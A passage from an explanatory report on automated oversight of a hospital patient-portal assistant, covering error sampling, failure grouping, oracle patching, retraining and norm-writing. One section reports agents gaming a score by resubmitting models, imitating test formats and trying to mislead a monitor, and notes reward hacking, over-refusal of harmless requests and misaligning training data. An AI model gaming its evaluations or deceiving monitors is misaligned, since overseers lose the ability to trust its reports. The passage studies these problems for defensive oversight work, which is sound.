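Unanimous dismissal is therefore weak evidence, and people have to re-read some of the dismissed cases. Reading a random sample lets them put an upper limit on the share of dismissals that are wrong. If that share were 1 per cent, a sample of 300 would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing no errors. A reader who finds none can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. For any sample of *n* cases with no errors, the 95 per cent upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

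With 10,000 dismissals, that result still allows 100 missed failures. Each error in the sample raises the limit.

| Wrong dismissals among 300 | Upper limit on the error rate | Possible missed failures among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 160 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 210 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 260 |

To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, the hospital needs a clean sample of about 3,000 cases, which would take one reviewer 30 days at 100 cases a day.

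An overall limit can also hide a bad result on one norm. If 500 of the 10,000 dismissals concern urgent symptoms, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Finding no error in 15 cases shows only that the error rate for urgent symptoms is below about 18 per cent. The hospital needs a separate, larger sample for each severe norm.

The calculation assumes that readers recognise every wrong dismissal. If they recognise only 80 per cent, the limit after a clean sample of 300 rises from 1 per cent to 1.25 per cent. Readers should not see the judge's verdict before reaching their own, so that it does not influence them.

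### Grouping the breaches

Software testers had to group failures long before AI agents did. A *fuzzer* feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and saves the ones that crash it. One bug can cause thousands of crashes, so testers remove duplicates. This lets them see roughly how many bugs there are and study an example of each, as *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) explains. One of the oldest methods, stack hashing, records the chain of functions running when the program crashed and groups crashes with matching records.

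*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) compared such groupings with actual repairs. Nine patches fixed all 57,142 crashes that one popular method had counted as unique. Stack hashing did better but still produced about 46 groups per bug. It also grouped different bugs together, as about 16 per cent of the hashes for one bug also matched crashes from another. In five cases, a bug's only crash shared its hash with a crash from a different bug, so removing duplicates would have discarded the only evidence of that bug.

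*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) measures the two mistakes separately. *Purity* is the share of cases that belong to the most common cause in their group, and it falls when a group mixes causes. *Inverse purity* is the share of cases that are in the main group for their cause, and it falls when one cause is split across many groups. Neither figure means much alone, because inverse purity is 100 per cent if every case is put in one group, and purity is 100 per cent if each case has its own group.

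One method groups failures using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers. On a program with eight bugs, stack hashing made 825 groups and embeddings made 22. Both had almost the same purity, the share of failures placed in a group dominated by their own cause. Inverse purity, the share of each bug's failures that land in a single group, rose from 18 per cent with stack hashing to 74 per cent with embeddings. Across 14 programs, the embedding method averaged 98 per cent purity. That is good enough for most purposes, but among 1,000 breaches it would leave 20 in groups dominated by another cause, and those 20 could easily include rare failures.

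When several groupings look about equally good, Herter and colleagues choose the one with the fewest groups, because any bug it hides will probably turn up in a later round of testing. At the hospital, a hidden failure will probably also turn up again, but possibly in a message to a patient rather than in testing.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic applied to conversations with its own assistant in 2024. A model summarises each conversation, the tool groups the summaries by their embeddings, and a model titles each group from a sample. On 19,476 synthetic conversations, the tool recovered the known categories with 94 per cent accuracy. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49. According to Anthropic's page about the tool, also titled *Clio* (2024), it is still in use and has been called Anthropic Insights since August 2026.

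Clio also helped Anthropic find wrong dismissals. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often safety classifiers flagged each group of conversations with how concerning a model rated it. Large differences showed what the classifiers often missed, such as translations of sexually explicit text. A hospital could group its dismissed candidates in the same way and direct its readers to the groups where two judges disagree. This finds errors faster than random sampling, but it won't find errors that both judges make.

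### Similar topics and similar faults

Grouping failures by topic is a poor basis for repair, because two replies about warfarin may need different patches, while a reply about warfarin and one about insulin may need the same patch. Later tools therefore try to group failures by fault. *ProbeLLM* (2026) includes the model's output and the result of the check in the text it embeds, so that the groups reflect how the model failed as well as what the question was about.

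| Basis for grouping | What lands together | Typical mistake in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Violated rule | Breaches of the same norm | Invented doses and doses copied from an outdated chart share a family |
| Embedding of the message | Breaches with similar wording or topic | All warfarin replies share a family, whatever is wrong with them |
| Model-written summary of the fault | Breaches the model describes alike | "Insufficient caution" absorbs unrelated faults |

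Grouping by rule is easy to do and to explain, but the families can be very broad. Huang and colleagues sorted 961 agent failures into eight fixed categories. The category for incomplete work held 264 failures, which their own method had spread across 163 narrower groups. A fixed list also can't anticipate faults peculiar to one system, according to *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026). Grouping by summary avoids that limit but depends on the instructions to the model. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), the researchers had to require names that described concrete behaviours, to stop the model from giving distinct faults the same vague label.

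A patch in the Flywheel changes the oracle, so the most useful summary of a failure explains why the oracle approved the reply, more than why the assistant wrote it. For example, if the oracle doesn't recognise brand names, one patch may fix how it judges replies about a dozen drugs.

A program that joins similar pairs can also group unrelated failures. If failure A resembles B and B resembles C, the program will put A and C together even when they have nothing in common. Huang and colleagues prevent this by requiring the members of each group, taken as a whole, to be more similar to one another than to anything outside the group. When they removed the requirement, the number of groups fell from 505 to 23, and one group held 650 of the 961 failures.

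Their stricter grouping was accurate. Two human annotators accepted 90 per cent of the descriptions assigned to a sample of failures and rejected 83 per cent of similar but wrong ones. But the grouping left fewer than two failures per group on average, and a reviewer who reads three examples from each group saves no time when most groups are that small. The failures came from 22 combinations of models and software, so one hospital's assistant would probably repeat failures more often, though how much more often is unknown. The demonstrations by Malomgré and Simoens do not show this, because they only order breaches by arrival, category or distance, and the medical demonstrations repair one breach at a time.

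An operator can test whether a family has a common cause by writing new cases that keep the supposed cause and change everything else. Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations of agent failures this way. Only 20 met the standard for a recurring fault, and in 48 the error did not recur in any new case, so a plausible explanation often applies only to the original failure.

### Three examples from each family

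A repair job records the size of the family, its risk score, a central example and a selection of others. Malomgré and Simoens would base the score on the signals used to rank candidate flaws, plus how often such cases occur in use, but they give no weights. The weights can affect which families rank highest. If the hospital multiplied severity by size, 300 wrong opening times at severity 1 would score 300, while 12 missed overdoses at severity 10 would score 120.

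If 1,000 breaches are grouped into 40 families, a reviewer who reads three examples from each reads 120 cases. This takes a little over a day, compared with ten days for all 1,000.

Suppose one family contains 200 replies with unsupported doses, and four of them, or 2 per cent, give an adult dose for a child. These four need a different patch because the oracle did not account for the patient's age. If the reviewer reads three random examples, the chance of seeing none of the four is 0.98³, or about 94 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer would have to read 105 of the 200. A reviewer who sees none may approve a patch for adult doses and consider the whole family repaired.

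### Who decides what people see

People keep the right to approve each repair, but whoever chooses the grouping method and the families' names, ranking and examples largely decides which failures they discuss. Such a choice can be a single line in a prompt. For example, a prompt in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) instructs the model that merges failure categories not to preserve "tiny one-off labels". That is sensible for research on common patterns, but in a hospital, a one-off failure might be the only overdose. Tamkin and colleagues likewise warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. A simple safeguard is to send every breach of a severe norm directly to a person if the breach fits no family.

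Existing families also affect how new failures are grouped. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a tool for analysing agent records and warns that an ageing set of categories can impose an outdated view on new data. The tool's simplest mode assigns each new step to the nearest existing group, however poor the fit. Another mode allows the answer "none of these", so new kinds of failure don't have to be placed in an old group.

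One reply to the agenda-setting objection is to choose varied examples. The program picks a first case, then repeatedly adds one that is far from all those already chosen. Zhong and colleagues also compare groups, such as different models on the same tasks, and favour actions that are unusually common in one group. In three collections of agent actions, a reviewer following their order reached the first confirmed problem after an average of 1, 4 and 3 actions, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order.

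The comparison between groups made a large difference in only one of the three collections. Without it, the averages were 1, 62 and 4. When Zhong and colleagues also dropped the rest of their weighting, which depends on how densely actions cluster, and kept only variety, the averages were 11, 149 and 40, no better than random reading. To use the comparison, a hospital would need groups to compare, such as breaches from before and after an update to the assistant. *ProbeLLM* pairs failures at the edge of a group with the most similar successes, so a reviewer could see where the fault stops.

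A second grouping, made independently on a different basis, may reveal rare failures that the first one hid. The four child-dose replies are hard to notice in a family defined by the medication norm, but they might form their own family if the second method groups by type of patient. Reviewers can then concentrate on cases that the two groupings place differently. As with judges, two groupings from similar models may hide the same cases, and *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies* notes that agreement between models cannot show that categories match human judgement. The paper checked its own categories against failure labels from experts.

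Reviewers also need access to the raw cases. Dar's tool keeps the full text of every step searchable, and in Hodoscope a reviewer can click through from a summary to the original action. A paediatrician who wonders about children's doses could search for "my son" and find the four replies in minutes. Search does little for reviewers who don't already suspect a problem, so the hospital should also have them read a few breaches each week, chosen at random rather than by an agent. Patients' privacy limits how widely the hospital can open the records. Anthropic handles a similar conflict by hiding raw conversations from most analysts and letting a few authorised staff read flagged ones.

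## How agents prepare patches

A repair job gives the refinement agent a failure family, a risk score and a few example cases. The agent uses these to draft a patch that should stop the failures and leave acceptable replies alone. Stopping the failures is easy, since an oracle could just block every message, so most of the work goes into limiting the damage to acceptable replies.

### What a patch can change

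The agent first chooses which part of the system to change.

| What changes | Example in the hospital | Risk if the patch is too broad |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | Block every reply that contains a certain phrase | Correct replies with the same phrase never reach patients |
| A threshold | Send dosing replies to a person at a lower level of uncertainty | Harmless cases fill the verification queue |
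| The oracle's score | Lower the score of replies that resemble a known failure | Good replies that resemble it score lower too |
| The coverage record | Mark a class of replies as audited | Replies that nobody has checked go out |
| The model's weights, the numbers it learns in training | Retrain the assistant to stop inventing doses | The assistant behaves differently on other subjects |

The Flywheel's patches change rules, thresholds, scores and coverage records in or around the oracle. Changing the assistant's weights means retraining the proposer, which Malomgré and Simoens want to avoid where possible. Their software also defines a type of patch that changes the norms, though none of their demonstrations uses it. A hospital that wants people to control the norms would have to stop agents from releasing such patches on their own.

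Patch locality depends on the claim that many failures need only a small change near the oracle, but Malomgré and Simoens don't estimate how many. They argue that an oracle can be easier to correct a little at a time than other safety mechanisms, but not that it is easier to verify.

A patch can have a wide effect without changing the assistant. Adding two words to a block list, for example, may change the outcome for thousands of replies, even though a reviewer can read the change in a second.

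### Lowering scores on a grid

The more mathematical of the two demonstrations uses points in a cube rather than patients or text. The oracle learned to score these points from a path that stands for expert behaviour. Points near the path should score high, but many points far from it also did. The program samples 8,000 points, or cells, and classifies those that score above 0.005 by their distance *d* from the path. Cells within 0.34 of the path are good, and those farther away are flaws. At the start there were 783 good cells and 4,927 flaws.

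Each patch lowers the scores around a centre *c*, by an amount that falls off with distance. The width *β* sets how quickly it falls off. Where patches overlap, their effects add up, to a maximum of 1:

suppression at *p* = min(1, sum over all patches of exp(−|*p* − *c*|² ÷ 2*β*²))

new score = max(0, old score − suppression)

A patch subtracts 1 at its centre, which is enough to remove any score. It subtracts 0.61 at a distance of one width and about 0.01 at three widths.

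The planner makes patches wider the farther they are from the good region:

*β* = 0.5 × (*d* − 0.34), but at least 0.03 and at most 0.30

The planner then protects the good cells in two ways. First, it lets a single patch take no more than 0.10 from the nearest good cell. If that cell is a distance *n* away, the widest safe patch has *β* = *n* ÷ √(−2 ln 0.10), or about *n* ÷ 2.15, and the planner caps the width at 90 per cent of this. Second, it adds up the effect of all the patches in the batch on each good cell. If a new patch would push the total above 0.10 anywhere, the planner searches for a narrower width that fits, and rejects the patch if it finds none.

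After 12 rounds, no flaws remained on the grid and all 783 good cells still counted as good. The planner had rejected only 12 patches. When the program gave every patch the same width of 0.05, it also kept the good cells but had not finished after 25 rounds.

Malomgré and Simoens give inconsistent totals for this demonstration. Their round-by-round results add up to 739 patches over 12 rounds, but in their comparison with the fixed width, the adaptive planner places 834 patches over 16 rounds. The comparison used slightly different data and a limit of 60 patches a round, which may explain the difference, but they don't say so.

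They also trace one patch through the whole process, and its arithmetic is easy to check. The flawed point lies 0.72 from the path and scores 0.68, so *β* is 0.5 × (0.72 − 0.34) = 0.19. The nearest good cell is 0.68 away, which would allow a width of up to 0.285, so 0.19 stands. The patch takes this much from the good cell:

exp(−0.68² ÷ (2 × 0.19²)) ≈ 0.0017

Malomgré and Simoens print 0.0003. Both figures are far below 0.10, so the planner accepts the patch either way.

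A larger problem is that the planner overestimates how many neighbouring flaws a patch removes. It counts a flaw as repaired if it lies within about 3.3 widths of the patch's centre, which is 0.62 for the traced patch (the trace itself gives 0.48). At 0.62, however, the patch lowers a flaw's score by only 0.005. To remove a neighbour that also scores 0.68, a single patch of this width has to be centred within about 0.17 of it. In the first round, the planner predicted that 87 patches would repair all 500 known flaws, but 412 flaws remained afterwards. The program reached zero flaws because it searched again after every round and patched what was left.

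This affects the person who approves a batch. The evidence in Malomgré and Simoens's sample batch consists of 60 patches made, 3 rejected and a "predicted coverage" of 142 flaws. An approver needs to know how many flaws remain when the program tests the patched oracle.

The test for "preserved" is also weak. A good cell counts as preserved while its score stays above 0.005, and by the demonstration's definitions every good cell starts above 0.86, so a cell could lose almost its whole score and still pass. The limit of 0.10 applies to each batch separately, so 12 batches could in principle remove a good cell's entire score. No cell fell that far in the results, but Malomgré and Simoens don't report how much the good cells lost.

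### From the grid to simulated robots

A message to a patient has no position in a cube, so an agent needs another measure of distance to lower the scores of similar messages. In a follow-up from November, *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) use the compressed list of numbers that a model produces to represent each situation. Two situations are close if their lists are similar.

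The follow-up patches a learned reward, a score that a simulated robot tries to increase as it learns to move by trial and error. The reward model learns from demonstrations and can mistakenly reward, for example, an odd standing pose, which the robot then holds instead of walking. A patch lowers the reward for that pose and similar ones before the robot trains. It therefore affects what the proposer learns, whereas the hospital patches only filter what the assistant has already written.

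The regression test is stricter than on the grid. A patch must not reduce the reward in any situation from the demonstrations. If it does, the program either narrows the patch until it passes or rejects it.

In four of five simulated bodies, the robots trained on patched rewards did better on average than those trained on unpatched ones. The table gives average returns, where higher is better.

| Simulated body | Unpatched | Patched, best version | Patched, range over five strictness settings |
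|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 342 | 341 | 339–341 |
| Hopper | 3,540 | 3,544 | 3,191–3,544 |
| Walker2d | 4,146 | 4,535 | 4,172–4,535 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,646 | 11,091 | 9,980–10,097 |
| Ant | 3,974 | 4,816 | 3,827–3,941 |

The last column makes the result look weaker. Malomgré and Simoens picked the best version of the patches for each body after seeing the scores. For HalfCheetah and Ant, all five strictness settings did worse than using no patches, and the reported gains come from an earlier version of the method. Walker2d was the only body for which every setting beat the unpatched reward. Each figure is also an average of only five training runs, which varied a good deal.

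Patches can also add rules that were absent from the demonstrations. In a simulation of four-legged robots in narrow corridors, patches for keeping a distance reduced collisions from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot, and patches for keeping right raised the time spent in the correct lane from 50 to 98 per cent. Strict enforcement made it harder for the robots to reach their goals. At one setting they kept to their lane 96 per cent of the time, but no group reached its goal even half the time.

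The patches were much less effective when the rules conflicted with the demonstrations. For a version of the Ant body, Malomgré and Simoens set limits on speed, tilt and joint movement that most of the demonstrated movements broke. Patches reduced the share of steps with a violation from 88.4 to 80.2 per cent. Checking the limits at every step and withholding the learned reward cut this share to 1.9 per cent, but the robot then hardly moved. Most of these runs stopped about halfway through the planned training.

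A separate test on the demonstration data suggests that the patches were so weak because they were narrow. A set of 1,063 patches left acceptable situations alone but noticeably lowered the reward in only 21.4 per cent of the violating ones.

Broad patching failed more severely. When the program treated anything outside the exact demonstrated range as a flaw and stopped at 1,000 patches, Swimmer's return fell from 342 to 36, below the 78 a robot achieved with no learned reward. Allowing some margin around the demonstrated range raised the return only to 191. The settings listed for building these patches permit no loss on the demonstrations, so the damage presumably came from nearby situations that the regression test did not include.

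This approach is attractive for human oversight because it is fast. A person may need hours to judge one case, but a program can look up 800 stored patches in under half a millisecond and so apply that judgement to every later case. Malomgré and Simoens used only automatic rules that take little compute in their experiments, so they have not yet shown that the approach works with human judgements.

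### Blocking "stop taking"

The patient-portal demonstration replaces the learned oracle with a simple program that starts each reply at a score of 1 and subtracts penalties for medication terms, signs of urgency, weak evidence and too low a level of review. Malomgré and Simoens test it on 15 fixed cases. Six are safe and routine, three contain unsafe medication advice, three contain unsafe interpretations of lab results, and three are borderline cases in which the assistant already proposes clinician review.

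| | Allowed | Blocked | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any patch | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| After the first batch | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| After the second batch | 9 | 6 | 0 |

All 15 cases reached the correct outcome. The enforcement layer blocked the six unsafe replies and let the borderline ones go to a clinician. In a harder version with 18 cases, escalations fell from 12 to none, also in two batches. Each batch repaired a single flaw, so one patch dealt with several similar cases. However, Malomgré and Simoens wrote the cases, norms and patch types themselves.

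One traced patch starts from the warfarin draft in which the checker found the phrase "stop taking". The evidence in that case conflicts, and the assistant proposes only a nurse's review. The refinement agent makes three changes:

- it adds "stop taking" to the oracle's block list;
- it requires clinician review for medication replies whenever the evidence is insufficient, conflicting or unknown;
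- it marks routine medication cases with conflicting evidence as audited.

One of the fixed cases reads "You should stop taking warfarin immediately". Before the patch, the enforcement layer escalated it because the oracle's uncertainty was too high. Now the phrase matches, and the oracle returns a safety score of 0 with an uncertainty of 0.05. The case passes the uncertainty test but fails the safety test, so the enforcement layer blocks it.

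The new block would also catch "Do not stop taking warfarin before you speak to us", and a patient who never gets that message may well stop. The norm behind the block prohibits the phrase only when the evidence is weak, but the block always applies. If a patient has an allergic reaction to an antibiotic and her chart fully supports telling her to stop taking it, the oracle will still block the reply. It will do so with near certainty, so the case never goes to a person, and the red team doesn't search for replies blocked by mistake.

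Requiring clinician review is a better-targeted change. It would catch "you can leave off the warfarin", which the phrase list misses, unless the assistant had proposed a clinician's review.

Marking the class as audited is harder to defend. The agent has found a failure among routine medication cases with conflicting evidence, which is a reason to trust that class less. The patch instead lowers the class's audit coverage uncertainty, as if people had checked it. After that, only the oracle's own score and uncertainty can stop a new kind of bad reply in this class from reaching the patient. This did no harm in the demonstration, because the borderline cases it released were going to a clinician anyway. A hospital could keep a patched class marked as unaudited until reviewers have read a sample of its replies and found no errors.

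In both demonstrations, programs found and confirmed the failures, then wrote and tested the patches, with no human reviewer involved. Malomgré and Simoens present the results as evidence that the parts work together, but make no claim of clinical safety. They leave open whether a clinician reading a summary of the warfarin patch would have noticed the problem with "stop taking".

### Testing for side effects

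The six routine cases in the portal demonstration serve as a regression test, since the enforcement layer should allow them before and after every patch. They concern refills, appointments, exercise, diet, improving symptoms and normal lab results. None is likely to contain "stop taking", so the test passes. Even if the six were a random sample of good replies, passing would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the patch damages fewer than about 39 per cent of good replies.

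Replaying the patch over past messages is more informative. Suppose the hospital's clinicians approved 10,000 replies last month, and the patched oracle would block 120 of them. A reviewer has to read only those 120, which takes a little over a day. If 90 of them begin with "do not stop taking", the fault is obvious. A replay can't show how the patch will affect kinds of messages the hospital has never received, such as questions about a new drug.

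Agents can write pairs of cases that differ in a single respect to test a patch. For example, one pair could be "You can stop taking warfarin" and "Do not stop taking warfarin", and another could be the same advice backed by strong evidence and by weak evidence. A good patch distinguishes between the two cases in each pair. The agent that drafted the patch is a poor choice to write the pairs, because it may overlook the same distinction in both the patch and the pairs.

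The hospital can also choose a milder patch. If the oracle sent replies containing "stop taking" to a clinician instead of blocking them, a mistake would take up a few minutes of the clinician's time, and the patient would still get an answer.

### When to retrain the assistant

A patch doesn't change what the assistant writes, so relying on patches leads to more errors and delays as the number of bad drafts grows. Suppose the assistant drafts 1,000 replies about doses a day and 300 of them are wrong. A patched oracle that catches 95 per cent of these still lets 15 through, and 285 patients have to wait for someone to write a proper reply. If retraining cuts the wrong drafts to 30, the same oracle lets through one or two and blocks the rest. Patches suit rare or urgent failures, and retraining is worth the expense when a failure is common.

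Retraining is harder to keep local. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026), makes it misbehave far outside that area. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) reports that a change that makes the model misbehave generally is more robust than a narrow one and fits the training data better. A model learns the narrow change only with an added training term. A hospital would train on corrected replies instead of bad ones, so the finding doesn't carry over directly. Still, retraining is harder to review than a block list, because a reviewer can't read a change in weights.

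Inspecting the training data offers only partial protection. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Agents that retrain models

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well agents can do this kind of repair. They chose ten known failures, including deception, obeying instructions hidden in data, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each one, they picked a small open model that showed the failure and had five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, try to fix the failure for up to 48 hours.

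Each agent repeats the same cycle. It reads a survey of earlier research and a shared table of results, chooses a method, and describes it in a short paper before seeing how well it works. A monitor compares the paper with the code and rejects methods that copy a stronger model or use test data. The agent then trains the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scores the result on test questions the agent never sees.

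The score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combine three to five tests for each failure with a geometric mean, so a method scores zero overall if any one test shows no improvement.

The best methods closed between 26 per cent (for sycophancy) and 96 per cent (for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of success) of the gap. They closed 40 per cent for claims that a source doesn't support and 39 per cent for hiding uncertainty, two failures that matter especially to a hospital.

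The gains carried over to tests that the agents had not worked on. The agents knew that a hidden test would follow but not which one. For all ten failures, the top method improved on the original model's result on that test. In audits with Petri, the improved models did better on almost every failure, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Using several tests was essential. When Chen and colleagues gave a team a single test for hidden instructions, the team's best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that test. On a second test it closed only 2.0 per cent, and on a third it made the model worse, widening the gap by 11.9 per cent. A hospital that judged patches by one set of warfarin questions could likewise expect improvements on that set that don't carry over to other questions.

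### How the agents compare with people

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to propose methods. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favours the agents. They saw a score after every attempt and could try again, while the researchers handed in a written idea and never saw a result. Each team's figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the best would appear about 8 points better than it was by luck alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. But many of the differences are too large for luck to explain. On jailbreaks, the best human idea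 closed 10 per cent of the gap and the best agent method closed 67 per cent.

An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. The difference is smaller for a whole project, since five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 and one researcher working for eight hours costs $1,200. The $4 excludes the training hardware, and 150 half-hour attempts need about 75 hours on a specialised chip.

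Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let agents choose the direction in 30 others, and found no measurable difference in how well the two groups did. They suggest that people should choose or build the tests, agents should search for methods, and people should then refine the best methods. This division of work is close to the Flywheel's, except that it uses tests where the Flywheel uses norms.

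In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65 per cent of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. The agent used the same audit to choose its data, so the 65 per cent is probably somewhat inflated.

### What the capability checks missed

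Chen and colleagues rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, because a model can avoid deception by refusing every request. They tested knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following with 200 to 300 questions each. A method failed if the modified model's 95 per cent confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the original model's.

That rule is lenient. With 200 questions and a score of around 60 per cent, each interval extends nearly 7 points either way, so two intervals can overlap even when the scores are 13 points apart. Chen and colleagues say that the check misses drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. All ten of the reported methods passed, even though instruction-following got worse for every one of them and fell by between 9.5 and 12 points for five.

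Because both versions of a model answered the same questions, a more sensitive check could have compared their answers question by question. Suppose the retrained model gets 24 questions wrong that the original got right, and 4 right that the original got wrong. Over 200 questions, that is a drop of 10 percentage points, which the interval rule would let through. But if retraining had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 4 would occur less than once in 5,000 comparisons. A hospital can compare its oracle before and after a patch in the same way.

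Refusing harmless requests was the most common side effect in the larger experiments, where Chen and colleagues had agents work on ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers had set up a check for such refusals beforehand. The method with the highest safety score, 48, failed this check, and the best one that passed scored 21.6. Of 73 rejected methods, 69 refused too much. The methods that refused too much were the equivalent of blocking "stop taking", and only this check kept them out of the results.

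Anthropic notes in its summary that accepted methods may also have weakened abilities that nobody measured.

### Attempts to cheat

An agent working towards a score may try to raise it without improving the model. Chen and colleagues searched the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent.

In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In one case, the agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10 cases the agent built training data that imitated the format of a test, and in 8 it tried to mislead the monitor about a plan that broke the rules. Some cases belong to more than one group. One of the resubmitted models reached the top three for the failure it targeted. None of the 39 became a reported method.

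The true number may be higher. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the methods, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases, so the checks may share the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder could choose favourable runs or tamper with the scoring. An operator can make resubmission pointless by scoring the winning method again on new questions. To detect a misleading description, a person or program has to check what the patch does.

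Another version of the paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). That title fits the evidence better, since every failure in the study already had several published tests. Chen and colleagues don't know whether the gains would survive further training. They also say their method can't yet handle new and rare failures, because an agent without a test has no score to improve. The hospital's agents have the same problem when a reply harms a patient in a way that no norm describes.

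## Setting the norms

The agents that find, confirm and repair failures depend on the norms. If a reply harms a patient in a way that no norm describes, every agent can do its work correctly while the harm continues. Somebody has to write the norms, put them in a form that agents can check, and revise them when they are wrong. In the Flywheel, a "governance authority" separate from the five roles does this, but Malomgré and Simoens do not describe it further.

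### From a sentence to a check

The Flywheel's software stores each norm as a record with a name, a description, a type, the details needed for the check, a severity and a weight. The type determines which test the checker runs. There are five types, and developers can add more.

| Type | What the program tests | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Whether the text contains a prohibited phrase, if necessary only when the evidence is weak | "Stop taking" in a reply based on conflicting evidence |
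| Pattern | Whether the text fits a template | "Take", then any number, then "tablets" |
| Multi-field condition | Whether several recorded facts fit together | A reply about an urgent symptom must go to urgent escalation |
| Spatial boundary | Whether a point lies close enough to known good examples | A delivery robot must stay near approved routes |
| Threshold rule | Whether a value triggers a stricter requirement | Replies to patients over 75 need fully supported evidence |

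The hospital also makes a value judgement when it sets the severity figure. If it doubles the severity of missed urgent symptoms, the red team spends more time on them and less on privacy. Malomgré and Simoens do not explain how the weight differs from the severity.

The patient-portal demonstration uses four norms, all keyword rules or multi-field conditions. One requires clinician review of medication advice. The program ranks the possible next steps as 0 (send the reply directly), 1 (nurse review), 2 (clinician review) and 3 (urgent escalation), and medication advice needs a rank of at least 2. The check doesn't examine the content of the advice, so even dangerous advice passes as long as a clinician is due to look at it.

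A keyword rule checks the text but loses most of the norm's meaning. Take the norm "do not give unsupported medical advice". A doctor knows roughly what counts as advice and as support. In the program, "advice" becomes a list of phrases, which misses rewordings and harm by omission, such as a reply that ignores the patient's chest pain. "Unsupported" becomes a label attached to the case before the check runs. If the label is wrong because the chart is out of date, the norm does not apply. The "stop taking" patch dropped the "unsupported" condition altogether.

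The loss also distorts the hospital's figures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies give unsupported advice, and the phrase list flags 30 of them and 40 harmless replies. The hospital counts 70 breaches instead of 50. If it then patches the oracle until the count reaches zero, the 20 bad replies that the list missed still go out, but the report shows none. A hospital can guard against this by keeping the original sentence next to the program's version and having clinicians judge a sample of replies against the original.

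### Why written norms stay incomplete

Krentsel and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, call the difference between what people want and what they have written down the *requirement gap*. They write about software built by agents, but norms have the same problem. The gap has four sources:

- omission, as when no norm covers children's doses;
- ambiguity, as when "urgent" means different things to a heart clinic and a skin clinic;
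- conflict, as when one norm demands a prompt answer and another demands a review that takes until morning;
- change, as when new medical guidance makes an old norm wrong.

People can leave out even basic requirements. In one of their examples, an agent had to speed up a program that stores data, but nobody had written down that the program must keep the data it receives. The agent achieved about six times the throughput by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing them.

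Certifying that a set of requirements has no gap would require showing that it permits exactly the behaviour that responsible people would accept. Krentsel and colleagues argue from five premises that this is generally impossible in an open, changing world.

1. People know more about what they want than they can state. They can judge a particular reply more easily than they can write the rule behind the judgement.
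2. People find out what they want by seeing what a system does. A company may realise that large refunds need a person's approval only after an agent pays out its first four-figure one.
3. Nobody can collect judgements on every case in advance, because that would require a complete description of the conditions the system will meet.
4. A model trained on past judgements cannot reliably supply the missing ones. Two models can match every recorded judgement and still disagree about a new case.
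5. Writing such a predictor by hand would require a formal account of how people use unstated knowledge and change their minds, which nobody has.

The fourth premise matters most for automated oversight. Suppose clinicians have approved 500 replies about paracetamol, all to adults. One model learns that such advice is acceptable for everyone, and another learns only that it is acceptable for adults. Both fit all 500 cases. When a parent asks about a baby, nobody can tell from the approvals which model is right, so someone has to make a new judgement.

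The argument has exceptions for narrow, fixed tasks. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a program can check every one. The hospital might manage a similarly complete check for the rule "never offer an appointment outside opening hours", but not for "do not give false reassurance".

These premises are a good reason to ask people about new cases, but giving people the final decision needs a further argument. The premises show that nobody can prove a set of norms complete, which is also true when people write the norms. Two clinicians who agreed about all 500 adults could disagree about the baby, and a good model might predict a committee's decision better than a single safety officer could. Krentsel and colleagues themselves expect more capable agents to resolve common gaps without help, leaving those that are rare or specific to an organisation, such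 as whether deleted files should stay deleted after someone restores a backup. They have not measured how fast this is happening.

### The argument from authority

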